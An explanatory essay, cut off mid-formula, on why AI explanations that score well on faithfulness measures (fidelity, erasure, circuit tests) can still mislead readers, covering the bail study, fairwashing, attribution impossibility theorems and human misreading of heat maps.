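# Why faithful explanations of AI models can still mislead people

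## What faithfulness scores measure and what readers need

An explanation of an AI model tells people why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. People need explanations because a modern model is a very large collection of numbers, adjusted during training, and nobody learns much by reading the numbers. A judge or a safety engineer can use an explanation to decide whether to follow the model's advice, or whether to put the model into service. For that to work, the explanation has to match what the model does, which researchers call faithfulness, and the person has to draw the right conclusion from it. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the field relies heavily on computed faithfulness scores, runs comparatively few user studies, and tends to assume that a better score means a better-informed reader.

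### Five forms of explanation

Some explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs without describing its inner workings. Importance scores assign a number to each part of an input and are often shown as a heat map. In an email marked as spam, for example, the words "free" and "prize" might be shaded red. A stand-in model is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, such as a page of if-then rules that reproduces a bank's loan decisions. A rationale is a reason in words, or a passage picked out of the input. For example, a travel assistant might recommend the early train and add that "the later one often misses the connection."

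Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept. If a unit in a photo-sorting model becomes active on pictures of cars and bicycles, a researcher may label it "wheel". A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The most studied example involves sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Mary and John met for lunch, and John passed the salt to", a language model should continue with "Mary", and the circuit is the set of components that pick out the right name.

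### Fidelity: does the stand-in give the same answers?

For stand-in models the usual test is fidelity. Call the original model B and the stand-in E. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

where L(E, B) is the expected disagreement: the average, over inputs x drawn from the data, of a penalty that is 1 when E(x) and B(x) differ and 0 when they agree. A stand-in that matches the model on 98 inputs in 100 has a fidelity of 0.98.

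Because the average runs over all the data, small groups hardly count. If one loan applicant in a hundred belongs to some minority, a stand-in could be wrong about every one of them and lose a single percentage point. A deeper limit is that fidelity compares answers and never the route to them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the point with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. The model answers "yes" when x₂ is zero or more. The stand-in answers "yes" when x₁ is zero or more. They never disagree, so fidelity is a perfect 1, and yet the stand-in makes no mention of the only input the model uses. If x₂ is something the law forbids the model to consider and x₁ is an innocent fact that happens to track it, a reader of the stand-in will clear a model that breaks the law. (The same paper tries a less tidy version on law students, with a model for bail decisions.)

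In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption that fails here, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

### Erasure: does the highlighted part matter?

Importance scores and highlighted rationales make a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and the natural check is to delete those parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that highlight their evidence, turned this into two numbers. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its chosen answer on the full input x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

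comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the spam filter is 95% sure of "spam". Its confidence falls to 30% without "free" and "prize", and to 90% with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.65, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. When an explanation scores every word instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, average the drops, and then average the results over the examples in a dataset. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still applies both measures to current language models, with cut-offs from 10% to 50%.

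*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out that perturbation tests of this kind do not check whether the altered input still resembles the model's training data, so some of the drop may come from the input's oddity rather than the loss of evidence. An email is slightly odd with two words missing and gibberish with half of them gone. The tests also rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. If an email contains both "free" and "complimentary", and either word is enough for the filter to flag it, deleting one changes nothing, even though the filter was using it.

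Erasure also doesn't show how the model interpreted the word. A reader who sees "prize" in red may well conclude that the filter would block a news item about the Nobel Prize. Deleting "prize" from the original email provides no evidence about that, because both numbers come only from that email and shortened copies of it.

### Circuit faithfulness: does the part behave like the whole?

To test a circuit, researchers leave its components running and ablate everything else, which means replacing the activity of the other components with something uninformative, for instance their activity on a different sentence. They then compare a score for the circuit with the same score for the whole model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use the normalised form

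F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the network with every component ablated. m is usually the gap between the network's raw scores for two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John". F is 0 when the circuit produces the same gap as the empty circuit, and 1 when it produces the same gap as the full network. If the full network favours "Mary" by 4 points, the empty circuit by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, F is 0.9.

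Researchers normally average the faithfulness score m over many prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the rest can still score close to 1. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found roughly this pattern in the best-known circuit of GPT-2, a small early language model. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. Scores were also substantially higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged first.

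The choice of replacement activity matters more, because it partly determines what the circuit has to explain. If researchers replace the rest of the network's activity with zeros, the circuit must include whatever recognises that a name should come next. If they use average activity from similar sentences instead, the average already supplies that information, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that no one can call a circuit the best for a task without also stating the ablation. F also doesn't distinguish the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit that had an F of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes.

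These tests cannot replace one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of importance-score methods, describes the existing measures of faithfulness as "inequivalent". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, for the step-by-step text that language models write before answering, optimising a model for one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve its scores on the others. Readers therefore learn little from the word "faithful" unless they know which test was used.

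### Faithful and convincing are different properties

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility, and argue that researchers should keep it strictly separate from faithfulness. They reason that a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model, and would not need the explanation. Human approval measures how convincing the explanation is. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a sensible-sounding reason and mistakenly believes the model used that reason.

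DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring how much each word mattered to the same accurate classifier of film reviews. One used attention, the weights by which the network mixes information from different words. The other used LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The attention scores agreed better with passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale where 1 is full agreement). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, the erasure test of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129). A reader choosing by eye would probably have picked the attention scores, even though they did worse on the erasure test. On two of the study's seven datasets, however, LIME did better on both measures.

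Jacovi and Goldberg also expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. An explanation can be perfectly faithful if it gives up simplicity. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to predict a single output.

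### What an explanation should do for its reader

Experimenters who study readers look for three main results, and they do not always move together.

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output. In forward tests, the person predicts outputs on new inputs, and in counterfactual tests, on altered versions of an input already explained. Baer and colleagues ran a forward test with 200 people and an invented AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Because the experimenters had written the rule, they could make a heat map that marked that stretch exactly, or shift it by a chosen amount. With fully correct maps, people predicted the AI's output 69% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 scored 80% or better, while many of the others stayed near chance.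 A correct map showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

Accurate prediction is an imperfect sign of understanding. Of those 23 good predictors, 12 could name the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern, though a rule about wavy lines is hard to put into words. People's own sense of having understood was also a poor guide. In the groups whose maps overlapped the true stretch by only 70% or 55%, average accuracy fell to 54% and 53%. Yet 40% and 37% of participants in those groups still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct maps.

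Because human subjects cost money, some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models often scored above 0.7 with no explanations or examples. Adding explanations changed the scores little, apparently because the models were solving the task themselves instead of working out what the model being explained would do.

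*Trust calibration* is the match between how far people trust a model's answers and how often those answers are right. Calibrating trust is different from raising it, which is harmful when the model is bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. A questionnaire about trust can miss both overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one.

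*Decision accuracy* is how often the person, with the model's help, gets the task right. Better calibration doesn't always improve it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) paid people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model about as good at the task as they were. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction improved calibration but not joint accuracy. Knowing that the model's confidence is low helps only if the person can make a better guess, and people may be unsure about the same cases. Explanations of single predictions had no perceivable effect even on calibration.

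The same explanation can also improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Readers would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and doubt the others, so their calibration and decisions would improve. But they would wrongly predict what the model would do if someone deleted a highlighted word, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Confidence can also rise when accuracy doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, but their confidence rose.

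### When an explanation misleads

Lakkaraju and Bastani define misleading explanations without using a faithfulness score. An explanation is misleading if, after seeing it, a person trusts a model that doesn't deserve trust or distrusts one that does. In their experiment, they estimated whether the model deserved trust by letting some participants read the model itself.

The same idea applies to conclusions other than whether to trust a model, such as what it relies on or what it will do next. An explanation misleads readers if they reach a different conclusion about the model than they would with full knowledge of it. An explanation that makes people distrust a sound model therefore misleads them too. Whether an explanation misleads also depends on the reader, since an engineer may not be misled by a chart that misleads a judge.

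An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation made sense as a fact about Casablanca, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard, calling an explanation "highly misleading" only when five separate predictor models, given the explanation, all mispredict the model it describes.

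A bad decision doesn't prove that an explanation misled anyone. Baer and colleagues note that an explanation can be right about the model but wrong about the task, as when it shows that the model relies on a meaningless pattern. Someone who understands that explanation and still accepts the model's answer is right about how the model works but knows too little about the subject.

### Three grades of evidence

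A reader who draws a wrong conclusion about a model may have misinterpreted the explanation, or the explanation may not have matched the model. How well an experiment can distinguish these two causes depends on what its designers knew about the explanation.

An explanation is *exact* when the reader sees the model itself, as in experiments that put every weight of a small house-price formula on the screen. The explanation and the model are then the same thing, so any false conclusion must come from how the reader interprets it. Fewer models qualify than the label "interpretable model" suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg treat that label as a claim that needs proof, and cite attention, which researchers once took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. Some systems are exact about only one thing. DeYoung and colleagues describe models in which one part selects a passage and another part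 answers from that passage alone. The reader can be certain what the answering part read, but can't tell from the passage why the selecting part chose it or how the answering part used it.

*Tested* explanations scored well on a stated measure, such as fidelity or comprehensiveness. If a reader still reaches a false verdict, the cause may be the reader or something the measure leaves out. Two examples are the stand-in that swaps x₁ for x₂ and the fully correct heat maps of Baer and colleagues, which were scored on their overlap with a region known in advance. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, the stand-in was never faithful, because it does not reflect how the model reasons. But a person deciding whether to deploy a model usually has the score and not the reasoning, so an explanation with a perfect score can still give them a false picture of the model.

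An explanation is *untested* if nobody measured its faithfulness or if its faithfulness is in doubt. GPT-4's reason about Casablanca is one example, since the model's next answer contradicted it. Experiments with untested explanations can show that people become more confident, or agree more, when they see a reason, but not that a faithful reason would have had the same effect.

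## Accurate imitations that leave out the deciding factor

A model's inputs tend to be correlated. People who earn more are more likely to own a home, and in many American cities a person's address predicts their race well. If a model relies on one of two correlated inputs, a stand-in that relies on the other will give mostly the same answers, so it will have high fidelity even though it gives readers the wrong reason for the model's answers.

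In an extreme example from a proof by Lakkaraju and Bastani, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, as in (0.7, 0.7) or (−1.2, −1.2), but the model uses only x₂ and the stand-in uses only x₁. If x₂ alone changes, so that (0.7, 0.7) becomes (0.7, −0.7), the model switches from "yes" to "no" while the stand-in stays at "yes". Anyone who had learned about the model from the stand-in would have expected no change. If the two inputs became completely unrelated, the model and the stand-in would agree only half the time.

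Measuring fidelity doesn't reveal this, because the inputs never differ in the data. Fidelity can also be high when the inputs don't match perfectly. If both inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a correlation of ρ, the model and the stand-in disagree in a share arccos(ρ)/π of cases. That share is 4.5% for a correlation of 0.99, which leaves a fidelity of 95.5%, and about 14% for a correlation of 0.9. Yet a court may well want to know about the missing or rare cases, such as a defendant of another race who is otherwise the same.

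### How closely an acceptable explanation can match

Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers the more realistic situation in which the permitted inputs together predict the forbidden ones fairly well. They assume that readers will trust a model if its explanation mentions the factors they want to see, mentions none that they object to, and has at least some minimum fidelity. The theorem then adds up three errors:

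- e is how often the best possible explanation, with no restrictions, disagrees with the model.
- r is how often the best model that readers would accept disagrees with the real one.
- a is the extra error from explaining that acceptable model using only acceptable factors.

Then some explanation that readers would accept disagrees with the real model at most e + 2r + a of the time. The r counts twice because the proof goes from the real model to the acceptable one and back. If e and r are each 1% and a is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so an explanation that never mentions race can have a fidelity of at least 96.5% to a model that uses race. The theorem does not show how often ordinary methods would produce such an explanation by accident.

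### The bail study

To find out whether people would believe explanations of this kind, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students. They showed each student the 37 facts recorded about each defendant in a dataset of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, and asked which ones a risk prediction should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to use prior jail time and past failures to appear in court.

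Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both approved factors. One of its rules classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. The model was a set of nested if-then rules, so the experimenters could show it to some participants and see how they judged it.

The explanations were also if-then rules. The method, which extends an earlier tool called MUSE, chooses from a large pool of candidate rules and balances agreement with the model against brevity. Lakkaraju and Bastani deleted every candidate that mentioned race or gender and added a bonus for each approved factor that appeared.

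In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions the approved factors | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
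| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with approved factors only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' verdicts seemed to depend on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and their written reasons were consistent with this. The explanation with both kinds of factor wrongly listed two facts that the model never used, but its readers still reached much the same verdict as people who saw the model.

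That explanation also had the highest fidelity, so a developer who cared only about fidelity would have picked it. But it beat the explanation limited to approved factors by just 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 people in a test set of 8,000. A developer could easily accept that small loss of fidelity for a tidier list of rules, without meaning to deceive anyone.

Participants were told beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The warning was correct and relevant, because the absence of race from correlational rules is no evidence that the model ignores race. Most of the students who saw rules without race and gender trusted the model anyway. Every group received the warning, so we can't tell from the study whether the warning had some smaller effect.

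The 41 participants were split into four groups of about ten, so one student could change a group's percentage by around ten points. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 70% and 88% could come from one or two people, so it is weak evidence that adding approved factors increased trust. A bigger limitation is that Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately designed the model to be objectionable and two of the explanations to hide this. The study therefore shows that high-fidelity explanations can mislead trained readers, but not how often they do.

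The six remaining students could use MUSE to ask, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races, and MUSE would show them rules that separated the defendants by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the approach makes sense because the student's question brings back the factor that the fixed explanation left out. The approach also depends on the reader knowing what to ask, and while most readers would think of race in a bail case, they might never think to ask about a hospital's brand of X-ray scanner.

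### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave a name to promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. They imagine that a group of people sues over a model's decisions and the company has to explain itself. Their program, LaundryML, searches for a list of rules that makes the following total small:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

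Disagreement is 1 minus the fidelity. Unfairness is the gap between how often two groups, such as men and women, receive a given prediction. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The program produces 50 candidate lists for each setting, and the company picks the one it likes.

On census data, the original model's rates of predicting a high income for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The chosen rules cut that gap to 5.8 points and still matched 90.8% of the model's predictions. When the experimenters ran an auditing tool on the rules instead of the model, gender fell from the second most important input to the last. On data about reoffending, the rules reduced the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but they matched only 74.8% of the model's predictions, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

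Explaining a single decision is much easier, because the rules only have to match one answer. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, LaundryML found rules that matched the rejection and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

Checking the rules on people outside the group that sued may not expose the trick. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using simple formulas as stand-ins for models on four datasets. The stand-ins could at least halve the apparent unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the respective datasets. Fidelity was about as high for new people, and even for other models trained on the same task. It was only slightly lower than for stand-ins with no fairness requirement, so the 81% mostly reflects how hard that model is to imitate. Aïvodji and colleagues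 suggest that auditors calculate the range of unfairness that stand-ins of a given fidelity could show. If the range is wide, one fair-looking stand-in is poor evidence that the model is fair.

A company may not need special software to hide the deciding factor. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that mostly lends to one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to another group, or if their income were twice as high. Both statements might be true of the model, and the bank can choose which to send.

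Aïvodji and colleagues showed experimentally that an imitation of an unfair model can look fair and still pass fidelity tests. They did not test whether people believe such explanations; the evidence for that comes from the bail study.

### What importance scores leave open about changed inputs

Importance scores can leave out what the reader needs even if nobody is trying to hide anything. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would happen if one fact about them changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of the most popular scoring methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot in general answer that question better than guessing.

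Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as typical cases from the training data or an all-black image. The theorem applies to any method that satisfies *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model only adds together separate contributions from each part of the input, each part's score depends only on its own contribution.

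The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline has to include something outside the range of changes the reader is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the model has to come from a family flexible enough to behave in any way within that range and differently outside it, as most neural networks do.

Suppose two models each compute an approval score from income alone. An applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at $40,000. Model A's score rises steadily and keeps rising past $40,000, while Model B's climbs to 0.7 at $30,000 and then falls, and is still falling at $40,000. By completeness, income gets an importance score of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in both models. A pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Both importance scores are correct, but the applicant cannot tell from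 them which model is in use.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible: for any score, and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family has both. Now take any rule for reading the scores, such as "a positive score means that more income helps". Let its sensitivity be its worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, and its specificity its worst-case chance of not reporting one that isn't. Then

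specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which random guessing also achieves. So a positive score does not establish that increasing an input will increase the output, and a score of zero does not establish that the input makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the second conclusion, treating scores near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

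These may be worst cases, and models trained on real data might not behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared what the scores implied with what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests were about single pixels, though, which few readers would want to know about.

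### Scores fitted to a question

The theorem has limits, and Bilodeau and colleagues set them out themselves. If the reader's question is about very small changes, the model's gradient, meaning its slope at that exact point, answers it correctly. For larger changes, someone with access to the model can simply try them. Suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit of input, and the question is whether moving one input by up to δ ever shifts the output by ε or more. After n random tries, the chance of missing such an effect is

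(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.6ⁿ, which falls below 8% after five tries. When ten inputs can change together, a 90% chance of detecting the effect takes roughly 20,000 tries, and the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

I think this is a good answer for an engineer who has a specific question and can run the model as often as they like. It gives little help to a loan applicant, who gets one letter, or to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

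Another solution is to know something about the model beforehand. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. A gradient isn't informative to someone who knows only that the model is smooth, nor are SHAP scores to someone who knows only that it is a decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which each method becomes informative.

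*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. Scoring whole groups of inputs can work in cases where separate scores fail. A lender could report one score for "address and race" together, which would at least avoid attributing the effect of both to address alone.

### Equally faithful explanations that disagree

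A person who receives one of several equally good explanations for a decision has no sign that the others exist. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. SHAP lists the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. A second run on the same model and application lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Alice would do quite different things to improve her chances depending on which list she got.

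The lists differ because SHAP fills in "missing" facts from a random sample of other people (100 in this case). On one large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, 42.9% of pairs of runs disagreed about the most important factor. On two smaller datasets, though, the usual top factor kept its place about 96% of the time. By a standard measure of distance between sets of scores, the reruns counted as stable because the scores had moved only slightly. But people read the order of the factors, and a slight change can reorder factors whose scores are close.

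Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, which can be reduced by using bigger samples and more computing. Correlated inputs also cause disagreement, which more computing can't remove. Suppose that two inputs are nearly copies of each other, and a bank retrains its model every month. One month's model may rely on the first input and the next month's on the second, with equal accuracy. A ranking of the inputs then has to change to stay faithful to each model, unless it leaves those two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such cases, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean.

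Faithfulness scores cannot always settle disagreements between explanations, because the tests can disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, which tests whether the cited features alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which tests how much removing them weakens it, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a spam filter is 95% sure about an email containing "free", "complimentary" and an exclamation mark. It needs only one of the two words, so removing "free" changes nothing, while removing the exclamation mark lowers its confidence to 90%. An explanation citing only the exclamation mark therefore scores better on comprehensiveness. One citing only "free" scores better on sufficiency, because the filter is 90% sure from that word alone and 10%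 sure from the exclamation mark alone.

Highlighting "free" scores well on sufficiency, since that word alone keeps the filter's output at 90%. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because removing "free" doesn't change the output while "complimentary" is still there. Highlighting the exclamation mark scores very poorly on sufficiency but higher than "free" on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the output by 5 points.

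Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. They apply this to credit refusals in the US, where lenders must send applicants a notice listing the "principal reasons". They found that the legal setting supported some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons but left others open.

Explanations of a network's inner workings have the same difficulty. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its answers perfectly. Each of these had on average 536 consistent interpretations of what its parts were computing. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the numbers for large models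 could be quite different. The choice of explanation matters to someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

There is some evidence of the same thing in real language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the activity of 12 selected neurons often made a model prefer "Simba", the halfway answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons each had the same effect alone. A researcher who had found only one subset might have presented it as the mechanism. The study is small, and Yavuz judged these subsets by the model's raw scores for the two answers, without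 checking what the model then wrote.

Circuits that look different can also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, so someone who compared only the diagrams would have concluded that the models copied rare words differently. But connections found with one kind of word also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests found no reliable evidence of more than one copying mechanism.

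## How people misread correct importance scores

A heat map over a sentence shades each word by how much it mattered to the model, with darker red for more important words. People can misread the map even when every shade is correct. They may misjudge how important a word was, or judge that correctly and then assume too much about why the model used it.

### An experiment with random colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested how well people judge a word's importance from its colour. They showed each of 50 online workers 150 short sentences from customer reviews. They described an AI that decides whether a review is positive or negative, and explained that redder words had influenced it more. For each sentence, the workers rated how important one word had been to the AI on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings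 in all.

Schuff and colleagues used no AI model and picked the colours at random, with new ones for every participant. With real importance scores, nobody could have told whether a high rating came from the colour or from the word, because a decent sentiment model relies on words like "horrible" and those words would usually be dark red. With random colours, "horrible" is as likely to be pale as dark, and so is a full stop. Such maps look odd, but a correct map of a real model can look odd too, since the model may well rely on full stops.

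Nobody can say which rating is the right one for a given shade. The study gets around this by looking for anything besides colour that changes the ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adds up separate contributions:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + the participant's own habits

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and it is flat if its factor makes no difference. The last term allows for people who give everything a high rating, or who react more strongly to colour than others. Cut-off points then turn the total into a rating, so a total of 4 becomes a rating of 4, and a total of 6 becomes a rating of 5.

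Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Redder words got higher ratings, except among the darkest shades, so people had mostly understood the display. But five other things also influenced the ratings.

Participants rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. The colour fills a box around the word, so a longer word puts more red on the screen. Participants gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. They also rated a word lower when its neighbours were darker, even though its own colour was the same. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people held back high ratings at first in case a deeper red appeared later.

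The fifth influence was the word's meaning. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people were partly answering the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. Some comments support this. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

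### Which effects came back

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and an imaginary fact-checking model. Word length and sentence length again affected ratings, and ratings again rose gradually, but darker neighbouring words no longer had an effect. The German study did not test sentiment. Capital letters, grammatical role and position in the sentence also affected ratings this time. People gave especially high ratings to numbers and expressions of time such as "today", and Schuff and colleagues think this is because such words matter more in fact-checking.

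In the German figures, words entirely in capitals scored 1.9 higher on the underlying scale than lower-case words. One rating point covers about 1.7 on that scale, so capitals raised ratings by roughly one point out of seven, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about two points. A capital first letter raised ratings by about a quarter of a point. Effects this small could easily reverse the order of two words with similar scores, but they won't make a pale word look crucial.

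Random colours might exaggerate the problem, so a third experiment used scores from a real sentiment model, calculated with integrated gradients. Nobody tested how faithful those scores were, but that doesn't affect whether people read the colours correctly. Word length and rank among neighbours still affected ratings, and word frequency did for the first time. Sentence length and sentiment had no significant effect, and ratings did not rise significantly over time. But only about 3,000 of the ratings in this experiment used the ordinary heat map, so it could have missed small effects.

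A year later, some of the same researchers ran a new study using Wikipedia sentences and another supposed fact-checker. In Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 64 people saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model. Word length, capitals, grammatical role and the sentence's place in the sequence influenced ratings in both groups.

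| Influence on ratings | English reviews, random colours | German fact-checking, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the sequence of sentences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
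| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes | No |

Only colour and word length mattered every time. The other effects seem to depend on the language, the task and the kind of text, so a designer can't assume that any one of them will appear in a new setting.

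The Wikipedia study mainly examined how neighbouring words affect people's reading of a word's importance score. People tended to rate a word as more important when its neighbour in the same phrase was darker on the heat map, as "New" might be beside "York", provided the word itself was neither very pale nor very dark. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores the pattern changed, and the word on the right of a phrase could push ratings either way. Some of the results with random colours were only just statistically significant. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof of existence, which seems fair because neighbouring words can change how people read a score, but the direction would be hard to predict.

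### Changing the display

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies on 60 people. Each person saw 50 sentences with an ordinary heat map, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts.

The bar charts gave every word a bar of the same width, separate from the text, so long words didn't get more colour. This removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues had also expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to their neighbours, because a bar has a visible top and bottom to measure against, but people still judged them that way.

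The corrected colours relied on the statistical model from the first experiment. For a word with score s and other properties x, such as its length, the model predicts a perceived importance u(s, x). The predicted bias is

b = u(s, x) − u(s, x₀)

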